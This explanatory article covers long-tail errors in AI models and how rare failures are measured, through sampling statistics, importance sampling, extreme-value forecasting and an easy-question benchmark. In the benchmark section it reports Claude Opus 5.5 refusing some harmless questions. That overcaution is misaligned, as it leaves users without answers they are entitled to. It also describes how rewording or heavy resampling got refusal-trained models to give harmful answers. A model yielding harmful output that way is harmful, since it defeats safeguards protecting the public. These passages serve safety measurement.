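# Rare inputs that large AI models still get wrong: unusual syntax, adversarial perturbations and hidden objects

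## What is a long-tail error?

A long-tail error is a mistake that an AI model makes on a rare kind of input. Large AI models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle common questions and pictures very reliably. They do worse on some unusual inputs, such as a sentence with an odd structure, a photograph altered to mislead the model, or a picture of an object half hidden behind another. Each kind is rare, but there are so many kinds that a widely used model receives some of these inputs every day.

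### Training data and the long tail

A model of this kind starts as a network of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program feeds the network examples (such as passages of text or labeled images), measures how wrong each prediction is, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. After very many adjustments, the network predicts well on examples like those it has seen. Those examples come in certain proportions, with a lot of news and very little medieval Finnish poetry. Statisticians call these proportions a distribution, which describes everything that can occur and how probable each thing is.

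Word frequencies are an example of a very lopsided distribution. In the 1920s George Kingsley Zipf counted the words in long texts and ranked them from most to least frequent. He found that the frequency of the word of rank r was roughly proportional to 1/r^α, with α close to 1. A distribution that follows this formula is called a Zipf distribution. If α is exactly 1, the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, and the third occurs a third as often as the first.

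In an idealised language of 100,000 words that follows the formula with α = 1, the 100 most common words make up about 43% of all running text. The 90,000 words below rank 10,000 each appear less than once in 120,000 words, but together they make up about 19% of the text. They form a long tail, which means many kinds of input that are each rare but together make up a noticeable share of the whole.

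Real text doesn't follow Zipf's law exactly. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws* describes a steeper drop among very infrequent words, so 19% is probably too high for actual English. In *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf's Law in English Texts*, Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016) fitted three exact versions of the law to 31,075 English texts, and the best version matched only about 40% of them. They call the law a rough approximation, but the lopsided shape of the distribution matters more here than the precise curve.

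Driving also has a long tail of rare situations. For *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched 6.39 million miles of driving logs from Waymo, the self-driving car company, for rare and difficult situations. Software flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers then discarded most of those, leaving about 0.03% of the total. The target scenes include a flock of birds, a falling scooter, and furniture or animals on the road. A driver could go years without encountering a falling scooter, but a fleet that covers millions of miles will encounter one or something equally odd.

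### Three senses of "rare"

Unusual syntax is rare in the sense that the training text contains little of it. Linguists' favourite example is centre-embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), a benchmark built from such sentences, includes "The cat that the dog chased meowed." Most people can follow that sentence, but most get lost when another layer is added, as in "The rat the cat the dog chased killed ate the malt." In *Constraints on multiple center-embedding of clauses* (2007), the linguist Fred Karlsson analysed 119 genuine cases of multiple centre-embedding from seven European languages. He found at most three levels in writing, practically no multiple centre-embedding in speech, and no sentences built like the one about the rat.

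*On the Distribution of Deep Clausal Embeddings* (Blasi, Cotterell and colleagues, 2019) examined much larger collections of text in 17 languages and found no such ceiling. Frequency kept falling with depth, quickly at first and then more slowly, with a heavy tail of very deep sentences. This conflicts less than it seems to with the earlier result, because Blasi and colleagues counted every clause inside another clause, including the easy ones that come at the end ("the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat"). They also suspect that a few of their deepest cases are garbled text, such as badly processed tables. Multiple centre-embedding remains so scarce that the stories in *The Natural Stories Corpus* (2017), a set of texts for studying how people read, were edited to include rare constructions.

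An adversarial perturbation is rare for a different reason. It is a small change to an input that should leave the right answer unchanged, but is chosen by search to make the model err. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. In one experiment on handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 to 1, changes with an average size of about 0.06 made small networks misclassify every test image. Random noise of the same size raised the error rate only from 2.0–2.1% to 2.2–2.6%.

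Chance almost never produces these inputs, but a search finds one next to practically every image, so how often they occur in practice depends on whether anybody is looking for them. As a possible explanation, Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the inputs are like rational numbers. A number picked at random from the number line is practically never a fraction, though there are fractions as close as you like to any point. They said that they did not know how often such inputs arise.

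Occlusion, in which something hides part or all of an object in an image, occurs in almost any photograph of a kitchen or a street, but each particular arrangement of objects is rare. If a model can recognize 1,000 kinds of object, and any of them can stand in front of any other in ten positions, there are about ten million possible arrangements, even with the same lighting and camera angle.

Occlusion also removes evidence. A centre-embedded sentence may be hard to untangle, but it contains everything a reader needs. If a mug's handle is out of sight, a model can only infer it from what mugs are usually like, and that inference fails on an unusual mug. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. In 16% of the cases where a model failed a question, the error involved an object that was partly hidden, overlapping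 or drawn over, such as keys bunched on a ring. An AI judge assigned these labels, so the figure is approximate, though a second AI judge arrived at the same share. Most of these pictures presumably still showed enough to answer the question, because the benchmark kept a group of related questions only if at least three of four people had solved the first one.

### Rare inputs and out-of-distribution inputs

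A rare input, such as a question about an obscure medieval abbey, has some examples in the training data. An out-of-distribution input is of a kind that is absent or nearly absent from that data, such as a question about an election held after the developers finished collecting it. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, treats both as part of the long tail, calling them "Forgotten Past" and "New Tail" respectively. The difference matters for the remedy, because more text from the same period might well cover the abbey but could not cover the election.

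In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) tested how much seeing a rare construction in training helps a model recognize it. They studied phrases like "a beautiful five days", which put "a" in front of a plural. Their training text, about 100 million words, had 2,448 of these phrases, or 0.02% of all utterances. They trained some small language models on the full text and others on the same text with every detected instance removed. A model passed a test item only if it rated the correct phrase above four corrupted versions, such as one with the words in the wrong order, so guessing would score 6.25%. Models that had seen the phrases scored around 70%, compared with 47% for those that hadn't.

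Removing the pattern therefore lowered the score by about 23 points but still left the models far above chance. The search for the phrase was not perfect, but control runs that allowed for 300 missed instances did not change the conclusion. Misra and Mahowald attribute the 47% largely to related, more common phrases such as "a few days". Whether "a beautiful five days" was a new kind of phrase for the second group of models or a variation on a familiar one therefore depends on how narrowly you define kinds.

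### What an average hides

Average-case error is the error rate on inputs as they naturally arrive. To get it, multiply the error on each kind of input by the share of inputs of that kind, and add up the results:

average error = p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ + …

where p is the share and e the error rate. Worst-case error is the error on the hardest inputs within some stated set, however seldom they occur. The digit networks of Szegedy and colleagues had an average-case error of about 2%. Once the set included every tiny change to each image, their worst-case error was 100%.

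Suppose that 1% of a model's inputs are rare, and that it gets 40% of the rare inputs and 1% of the common ones wrong. Its overall error is 0.01 × 40% + 0.99 × 1% = 1.39%. Now suppose that a new version cuts the error on common inputs to 0.1% but leaves the error on rare inputs at 40%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Error on common inputs (99% of all inputs) | 1% | 0.1% |
| Error on rare inputs (1% of all inputs) | 40% | 40% |
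| Overall error | 1.39% | about 0.5% |
| Rare inputs' share of all errors | 29% | 80% |

The overall error has dropped by almost two thirds, but the error on rare inputs has not changed. The overall figure also barely reflects improvements on rare inputs. If the old version had instead halved its error on them, from 40% to 20%, the overall error would have fallen only from 1.39% to 1.19%.

The same arithmetic gives different results for different people. Someone for whom half of all inputs are of the rare kind would see an error rate of 20.5% from the old version and about 20% from the new one. Badhe and colleagues describe research in which language models often failed on reasoning tasks in African American Vernacular English that they solved reliably in standardised English. Such inputs are ordinary for speakers of that dialect. The survey also describes a medical system that reads scans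 with high overall accuracy but keeps missing a rare but aggressive subtype of cancer.

Scores on common inputs are also a poor guide to which model handles rare inputs better. *LongTail-Swap* (2025), which tests how well language models handle rare words, found that performance differed much more between model designs on rare words than on frequent ones.

### Consistent and intermittent errors

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on different tries. A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time. An intermittent error appears on only some tries. Kelly and colleagues put each question to each model six times. Under their strictest score, a model must answer four versions of a question correctly on every try. On average, about half of the models' shortfall on this score came from questions they got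 wrong all six times, and about half from questions they got wrong one to five times. Six tries separate the two kinds of error only roughly, since a model that gets a question wrong 90% of the time will still miss all six about half the time.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, make a similar division with an older tool from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and variance is the scatter among answers. They correspond closely, but not exactly, to consistent and intermittent errors. For example, a model that answers a question six times and gives six different wrong answers fails every time, but much of its error is variance.

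The distinction matters because asking the same question several times and combining the answers can remove much of the intermittent error, but not a mistake that recurs every time. Intermittent errors can also occur on ordinary questions. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) is about such cases, in which the model's behaviour is rare but the input may be typical.

### Two expectations about scale

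Researchers use "scale" to mean the combined size of a model, its training data and its training computation. Scaling laws, fitted formulas for how error falls as scale grows, have described average performance well. Expectations about the tail fall into two broad groups.

One view is that larger models and more training data will eventually fix most long-tail errors. A pattern that occurs once in a million sentences appears about 100 times in 100 million sentences and a million times in a trillion, so a large model may see many examples of a pattern that a small model rarely sees. Larger models also have more room to store unusual cases, and Badhe and colleagues cite evidence that they lose less of the long tail. A model also doesn't need examples of every rare pattern if it can infer some from related common ones, as Misra and Mahowald's models did.

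The other expectation is that the tail needs its own methods. Badhe and colleagues report that scale has mainly improved models' knowledge of frequent facts, and argue that the rarer a fact is, the more resources a model needs to learn it. They suggest that models might look up rare facts in outside sources instead. Many of the models in their survey, such as GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x7B, are now several generations old. Adversarial perturbations pose a separate difficulty, because a bigger sample of ordinary images will still contain practically none of them. Hägele and colleagues concluded that scale alone seems unlikely to remove the inconsistent part of models' errors. In one family of models, the larger ones made fewer errors overall, but on the hardest questions inconsistency accounted for a growing share of the remaining errors, though that trend was noisy.

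People who expect larger models to fix these errors can argue that a model that had learned well enough what a cat looks like would not misclassify one because of invisible changes to the pixels, even if it had never trained on such changes. Sceptics can reply that there will always be a rarer kind of input. Both could be right about different failures, because some come from a shortage of examples, some from a deliberate search for weak spots and some from missing evidence. A falling overall error rate is consistent with either view, so testing them requires measuring the error rate for each rare kind of input separately, in models of several sizes.

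## How do you measure an error that almost never happens?

An ordinary test of a few hundred questions will reveal an error that a model makes 5% of the time, but it will probably miss one that occurs once in 100,000 answers. Researchers have several ways to measure such errors, and the right one depends on how rare the error is and whether anybody knows what kind of input causes it.

### Testing rare inputs separately

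The simplest approach is to group the test questions by how common they are and report the error rate for each group, but the rare groups often contain too few questions. In a random sample of 10,000 questions, a kind that makes up 1% of inputs appears only about 100 times. If the model gets 40 of those wrong, the 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, which is too wide to tell whether a later version with 35 wrong answers has improved. Testers therefore collect far more rare questions than a random sample would contain. With 2,500 of them, the margin shrinks to about 2 points. Testers then weight each group's error rate by its real share of inputs to calculate the overall error rate.

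Testing a rare topic directly can reveal very rare failures. If one question in 100,000 is about an obscure medieval abbey, and a model gets 40% of those wrong, it makes only four errors about abbeys per million questions. A test with 100 questions about abbeys would expose the problem, but someone would first have to think of testing that topic.

Testers also need to know how common each kind of input is. Misra and Mahowald could count phrases like "a beautiful five days" because they had the whole training text. The leading developers don't publish their training text, so outsiders have to use a substitute, such as word counts from public text. Natural frequency means very little for adversarial perturbations, so researchers instead report robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs the model still classifies correctly after the strongest tested perturbation within a fixed size limit.

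### Asking the same question many times

Asking each question repeatedly isolates intermittent errors, which sorting the questions doesn't do. Two measures summarise the results: pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers to a question is correct, and pass^k, the probability that all k are correct. They are equal when k is 1.

Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, suits programming, where you can generate several programs, run them and keep one that works. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) gives the standard way to estimate it. A customer-service system has to get the same request right every time, so *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark that includes customer-service tasks, introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed.

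If a model gives n answers to a question and c of them are correct, the estimates are:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and it is zero if k is larger than n. The formula for pass^k is therefore the share of groups of k answers that contain only correct answers. The formula for pass@k is 1 minus the share of groups that contain only wrong answers.

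Suppose a model answers a question six times and gets five right. There are 15 possible groups of four answers. Five of those groups leave out the wrong answer, so pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%. Every group contains at least one correct answer, so pass@4 is 100%.

| Correct answers out of 6 | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 100% | 7% |
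| 3 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 93% | 0% |
| 1 | 17% | 67% | 0% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average. With five correct answers out of six, it gives (5/6)^4, or 48%. The equivalent shortcut for pass@k gives too low a figure, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* points out. The formulas above are right on average, but with six tries they are crude for any single question. For example, a model that gets a question right half the time has a true pass^4 of about 6%, but three correct answers out of six give an estimate of zero.

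Kelly and colleagues calculate their strictest score by multiplying together the pass^4 scores for the four versions of a question. A model that answers each version correctly in five of six runs scores only about 1%.

Pass@k and pass^k can rank models very differently. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that use software to carry out tasks in several steps, on 507 business tasks with 20 tries at each. Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20, solving 93.89% of tasks at least once, but it solved only 17.60% on all 20 tries (pass^20), so most of its errors were intermittent. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on pass@1, with 58.31%, but second on pass^20, with 46.89%. If its chance of success had been 58% on every task, its pass^20 would have been about 1 in 50,000. It must have been very reliable on nearly half of the tasks and much worse on the others, which suggests that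 its errors were consistent or nearly so.

A low pass^k alone doesn't show that errors are consistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which gave agents three attempts at each analytical task, reports a pass^3 of zero for 11 of 13 agents on one type of task and concludes that the failures recur. But an agent that solved every task of that type on two of its three attempts would also score zero. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) provides more information by sorting tasks into those that an agent solves on every run, on some runs or never. The last group contains the consistent errors, along with a few tasks on which the agent was merely unlucky.

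The formulas also require the tries to be independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that generate one program, run many tests on it and treat each test as a separate try. A single bug can make many of those tests fail together, so they are not independent.

### When no failure turns up

With twenty tries, a tester cannot distinguish an error rate of 1 in 1,000 from zero. More tries help, but at some point the tester will have a long run of correct answers and no failures to count. Such a run still puts an upper limit on the error rate.

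Suppose that the true error rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the error rate at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is approximately −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, the limit is 3/3,000, or 1 in 1,000. A model with an error rate that high or higher would have less than a 5% chance of such a run, so you can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower. With one failure in n trials, the limit rises to about 4.7/n.

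If a model is used 100 million times a day, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 100,000 failures a day, and a rate of one in a million would still mean about 100. Showing that the rate is no higher than one in a million takes three million trials without an error. The same arithmetic determines how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a crash before its record is strong evidence that it is safe.

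The limit also applies only to the kind of trial tested. After three thousand repetitions of one question, you still know little about another question, or even about the same question in other words. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) studied how small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, respond to harmful requests that developers had trained them to refuse. They estimated that Llama-3.1-8B would give a harmful answer to one request about once in eight million tries. For a rewording with practically the same meaning, the estimate was 28%.

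Testing a model only once on each request can be misleading. In one experiment, Llama-3.1-8B answered each of 313 harmful requests once and gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Finally, a person or program has to notice the failures. If a grader misses half of them, n trials with no recorded failures only limit the true failure rate to 6/n.

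### Rates too small to sample

Three million trials may be feasible, but three billion are usually too many to run. Importance sampling reduces the number of trials needed by deliberately making failures more common, then correcting the estimated failure rate to account for this. This is like adding rare questions to a test, except that a program works out which inputs or answers to add.

Suppose that a model fails only when its input contains a certain word, and that this word occurs in one input per million. Draw 1,000 inputs from an altered source in which half of the inputs contain the word. About 500 will fail. The altered source produces such inputs 500,000 times as often as the real one, so each failure should count as only 1/500,000 of a failure. Together they add up to 0.001 failures in 1,000 inputs, which is one in a million, the correct rate. In general:

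estimated rate = (1/n) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over all failures x

where p(x) is the real probability of x and q(x) is its probability in the altered source. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered source can produce every failure that the real one can. In practice, if the altered source hardly ever produces some important kind of failure, most runs will miss it and the estimate will be too low.

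Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested estimation methods on three very small language models, with one, two and four layers (successive stages of processing). They gave the models random text of eight kinds, such as fragments of Python code or Spanish. The rare event was a model rating one particular token, a word or piece of a word, as the most likely to come next. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind, then chose target tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method got only 65,536 runs, so ordinary sampling would usually not have produced the target token even once.

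One version of importance sampling measured how much each input token tended to raise the target's score and used the helpful tokens more often. Another took a random walk, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that gave the target a high score, so it could find tokens that worked together. The first version did better on the smaller models, and the random walk on the larger ones.

Wu and Hilton also tried extrapolation, which doesn't need to find a single failure. Their main version works as follows:

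1. Run the model on ordinary inputs and record its activations, the numbers it computes internally, just before it picks a token.
2. Split each set of activations into a part that bears on the target token and a remainder.
3. Combine every first part with every remainder, as if the two were independent. Ten thousand runs give 100 million combinations.
4. Count the share of combinations that would make the model pick the target.

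Both kinds of importance sampling beat this method, and all three beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some failures may be impossible to find by search. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns an input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but you could easily estimate the code's probability by treating the codes as random.

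The ranking depends partly on how you score the estimates. Wu and Hilton's score was undefined when an estimate was zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) used the same models and targets, but with a score that can handle zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often estimated zero for the rarest targets because it had found no input that produced them.

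Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that divides a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It repeatedly keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target and makes varied copies of them, until they reach the target. The estimate is the product of the shares that survive each round, so if one in ten survives each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. This method was the best on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, and it roughly tied with Wu and Hilton's older extrapolation method on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation did better because its estimates tend to be too high. Overestimates may be acceptable to someone checking for a catastrophe, but they would be a nuisance to someone who has to investigate every alarm.

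None of these estimates is precise. Parulekar and Liu report that errors varied across targets with a standard deviation of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten, or a factor of 4 to more than 1,000. Even the "true" probabilities are uncertain for the rarest events, because an event with a probability of one in a billion turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which gives a standard error of 48%. All of this evidence comes from models with at most four layers, run on strings of unrelated tokens.

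Other researchers have estimated the probabilities of whole answers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* examines how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. A program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model rewrite the rest, and favoured rewrites that scored as harder to read. It then reweighted the results to correct for this preference. Using about as much generated text as 4.2 million ordinary samples, it estimated probabilities several orders of magnitude below what ordinary sampling could detect. The smallest estimates had nothing to be checked against. Doubling the length of the runs changed some of them by almost their full value, so they are probably right only to the nearest power of ten. Many of the hardest texts were gibberish, including one that repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times.

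Angell and colleagues tested larger models, with up to about 14 billion parameters. They altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results to correct for the change. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 direct samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a rate near 1 in 10,000. However, 10,000 direct samples can't confirm much smaller estimates, such as the one in eight million above. The method also requires access to the model's parameters, so outsiders can't use it on closed models such as Claude or GPT-6.

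All of these methods estimate one small probability at a time, but a developer may be more interested in the worst result among the next 100,000 queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by the AI company Anthropic, forecasts this from a much smaller test. It uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like.

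For each test query, they measured the probability p that the model would show the unwanted behaviour. They took the ten queries with the highest p, converted each p to a score s = −log(−log p), and fitted a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × s + b

Here 1/n is the share of queries that score at least s. Extending the line to a larger n gives the expected p of the worst query among n queries. Each time the number of queries grows tenfold, −log p shrinks by the same factor. If the worst query in 100 has a p of 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10^−4, then −log p (base 10) has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. It should then be about 2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 (a p of 1 in 460) and about 1.8 for the worst in 100,000 (1 in 60).

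Jones and colleagues tested this by asking several Claude models for instructions for making dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries rather than only the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. It also underestimated the value 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the extreme-value method.

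Those figures are for the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute to calculate. In a smaller experiment with freely generated answers, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). The forecasts assume that future queries resemble the test queries, which is reasonable for ordinary users but not for an attacker who studies the model and changes tactics.

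### How bad are the errors?

All the methods so far treat every error as equal, although getting a date wrong is much less serious than inventing a court ruling. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, borrowed a formula from the study of earthquakes to describe how severe a model's errors are:

log₁₀ N = a − b × m

N is the number of errors with a severity of at least m, and b measures how quickly that number falls as severity rises. If b is 1, raising m by one point cuts N to a tenth. If b is 0.5, it cuts N to about a third, so a lower b means a larger share of errors are severe.

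Wang gave 10,000 AI-written factual questions to 21 open-weight models and scored each answer from 0 (correct) to 4 (mostly made up), in steps of half a point. To estimate b, he chose a cut-off for each model, took the average severity of the errors at or above it, and calculated:

b = 0.434 / (average severity − cut-off + 0.25)

For example, an average of 2.7 above a cut-off of 2.5 gives a b of about 0.96.

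Based on human scores, 85 of the 210 possible pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of b. Based on AI judges' scores, there were 31 such pairs. Wang's main example is DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B, which both got 58.6% of the questions wrong but had b values of 0.66 and 1.12 respectively.

This example is weaker than it looks because Wang's full results use a cut-off of 0.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 2.5 for Ministral-14B, so their b values describe different parts of the scale. With a cut-off of 0.5, Ministral-14B's b is about 0.53, lower than DeepSeek's. The two models also made almost the same number of severe errors (severity 3 or more), 4,261 and 4,260 per million questions.

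Simple counts of severe errors are better evidence that models with similar accuracy can differ in how often they make severe errors. Qwen3-Next-80B made 3,252 severe errors per million and Mistral-Medium-3 made 7,574, though both got about 59% of the questions wrong. A standard test found 58 pairs of models with similar accuracy but significantly different rates of severe error. The absolute numbers are probably too high because the AI judges were harsh. In a pilot with 100 answers, a human rater agreed with only about a fifth of their "severe" verdicts.

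You can't use a model's minor errors to predict its severe ones. Wang tried to predict the number of severe errors on hard questions from the errors on easy ones, and came within a factor of 1.5 for only 4 of the 21 models. The predictions were mostly too low because hard questions produced more errors at every level of severity.

Wang found that larger models had heavier tails, but this result depends on how the cut-off is chosen. Among dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, the correlation between size and b was −0.56 with AI judges and −0.86 with human raters. Wang suggests that larger models make fewer small slips, so a greater share of their remaining errors are fabrications. With the same cut-off of 1.5 for every model, however, the correlation becomes +0.84, which would mean that larger models have lighter tails.

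Even if a larger share of errors are severe in larger models, the number of severe errors can still fall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 4 billion parameters made 62,742 severe errors per million questions, compared with 8,509 for the 12-billion model and 5,801 for the 27-billion model. The drop from the smallest model may be partly an artefact, because one of the two AI judges often failed to score small models' answers. The rates for the two larger models are based on only about 34 and 23 severe errors in some 4,000 questions, too few to establish a trend.

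## Do the best models still fail easy questions?

The best models of late 2026 still fail some questions that most people find easy, though the strongest now fails very few. Most of the evidence comes from Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 questions that Kelly and colleagues at Google published in November 2026. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of the ones in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

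### How Google's researchers chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues began with social-media posts in which people had shared elementary mistakes by AI models. From these posts and a pilot set of 500 questions they drew up a list of 23 basic skills, such as counting objects, following a formatting rule or keeping track of where something has moved. They then built the test in five steps:

1. They wrote new questions for each skill. A question stayed only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, need no special knowledge, and make a model look absurd if it failed. This left 321 questions.
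2. They wrote variants of each question by changing names, reordering clauses or altering the picture. A variant stayed only if at least one of seven models failed it. This left 315 families of five, each with an original question and four variants.
3. Four people tried each original question with pen and paper, but no calculator or internet. If fewer than three of them got it right, the whole family went. This removed 64 families.
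4. An audit removed another 115 families for faults such as ambiguous wording, a wrong reference answer or variants that changed the task.
5. They dropped one variant from each remaining family, which left 136 families of four.

The audit threw out nearly half of the question families that people had found easy, so simple questions with one clear answer are evidently hard to write.

People answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, usually in about a minute each. That figure somewhat overstates how well people do, because removing the questions that two or more people failed guaranteed a score of at least 75%. On all 315 original questions, people scored 80.3%.

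### Scores of the leading and weaker models

Eighteen models answered every question six times, without searching the web or running code. The table shows ten of them, each at the highest reasoning effort, the setting for how much intermediate text a model may produce before it answers. Family pass^4, Kelly and colleagues' strictest score, requires 16 correct answers, four to each of the four questions in a family. The last column shows what that score would be if errors were independent and equally likely on every answer.

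| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | Family pass^4 | Family pass^4 if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 85.8% | 59% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 98.0% | 83.4% | 59% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
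| Claude Fable 5.1 | 85.7% | 89.9% | 49.7% | 8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 89.4% | 41.6% | 6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 25.6% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Twelve of the 18 models have a higher pass@1 than the 90.8% that individual people scored, so the test doesn't show that people are reliable and models are not. People's family pass^4 is unknown because they answered only the original questions, and only once each. If a person's errors were independent, 90.8% per answer would give a family pass^4 of 21%, though people presumably repeat some of their mistakes too.

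The small, cheap models at the bottom of the table score much lower than the flagships. But size doesn't explain the whole ranking. Gemini 4 Neon, Google's middle model, scored above its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, although both scores have a margin of error of about six points. Claude Opus 5.5 scored below the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, partly because it refused to answer some harmless questions.

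New versions have brought large gains. Family pass^4 rose from 83.4% for GPT-6 Astra to 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, and from 49.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 73.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. Refusals account for little of the Claude gain, since the score still rises from 54.7% to 76.9% if refusals and other missing answers are counted as correct.

The pass@4 column suggests that the Astra models improved almost entirely by making fewer intermittent errors, while the newer Claude Fable model also got rid of many consistent errors. A model loses points on pass@4 almost only for questions that it gets wrong every time or nearly every time. This loss stayed at about 2% for the Astra models but fell from 10.1% to 4.7% between the two Claude Fable versions.

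### Where one model's 73 errors fell

GPT-6.2 Astra gave 3,264 answers (544 questions, six times each), and 73 of them were wrong. If each answer had the same 2.2% chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, the chance of 16 correct answers would be:

0.978^16 ≈ 0.70

The observed figure is 92.4% because the errors fell on only 14 questions. The published scores are precise enough to work this out, since only one combination gives 73 wrong answers, a pass@4 of 97.9% and a pass^4 of 97.5%. The model got 11 questions wrong all six times, one wrong five times, and two wrong once each.

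11 × 6 + 5 + 1 + 1 = 73

It answered the other 530 questions correctly every time. The 12 questions it failed always or nearly always belong to nine families, which score zero. The two single slips belong to two other families, which score 1/3 each, the pass^4 for five correct answers out of six. The remaining 125 families are perfect:

(125 + 1/3 + 1/3) / 136 = 92.4%

Nearly all of this model's errors are therefore consistent. Taking the majority answer from six attempts at each question would correct two of its wrong answers and leave 12. Repeated attempts would help the average model more, since about half of its shortfall comes from intermittent errors.

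Some of those 12 errors may be correct answers marked wrong. If a reference answer is wrong, a good model would contradict it every time, which would look like a consistent error. When Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 review the wrong answers of all 18 models, it flagged only 3% as possibly correct or defensible. But a few wrong reference answers would make up a larger share of the strongest model's errors, because it makes so few others.

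### Different models fail the same question

When the top 12 models got any question in a family wrong, they missed only one of the four in 61% to 85% of cases. So these models can generally count mugs or follow an arrow, but something about a particular picture or wording makes them fail.

Several models often fail the same question in a family. In families that at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for 61% of the failed tries on average. If each model had failed a random question in the family, the figure would have been 43%. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question. It accounted for 78 failures in 108 tries, compared with 11 failures on the other three questions combined. Models from three competing companies made these errors, so checking one model's answer against another's will miss some of them.

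### What goes wrong

About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception, although only 58% of the questions included an image. The most common visual error was misjudging a position, a direction or a path (31% of all wrong answers), followed by miscounting objects (23%). Of 303 miscounts, 173 were near misses, such as being off by one.

On this test, 16% of failures involved hidden or overlapping objects, and these failures were concentrated in 53 of the 544 questions. Occlusion is thus a noticeable cause of failure, but far from the main one.

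In 8% of the wrong answers, the model answered a more familiar question than the one it was asked. For example, it gave the textbook solution to a well-known riddle after the testers had changed its key condition, or it accepted a false premise. The original riddle is presumably common in training data and the altered one very rare, so this is a fairly clear example of a long-tail error.

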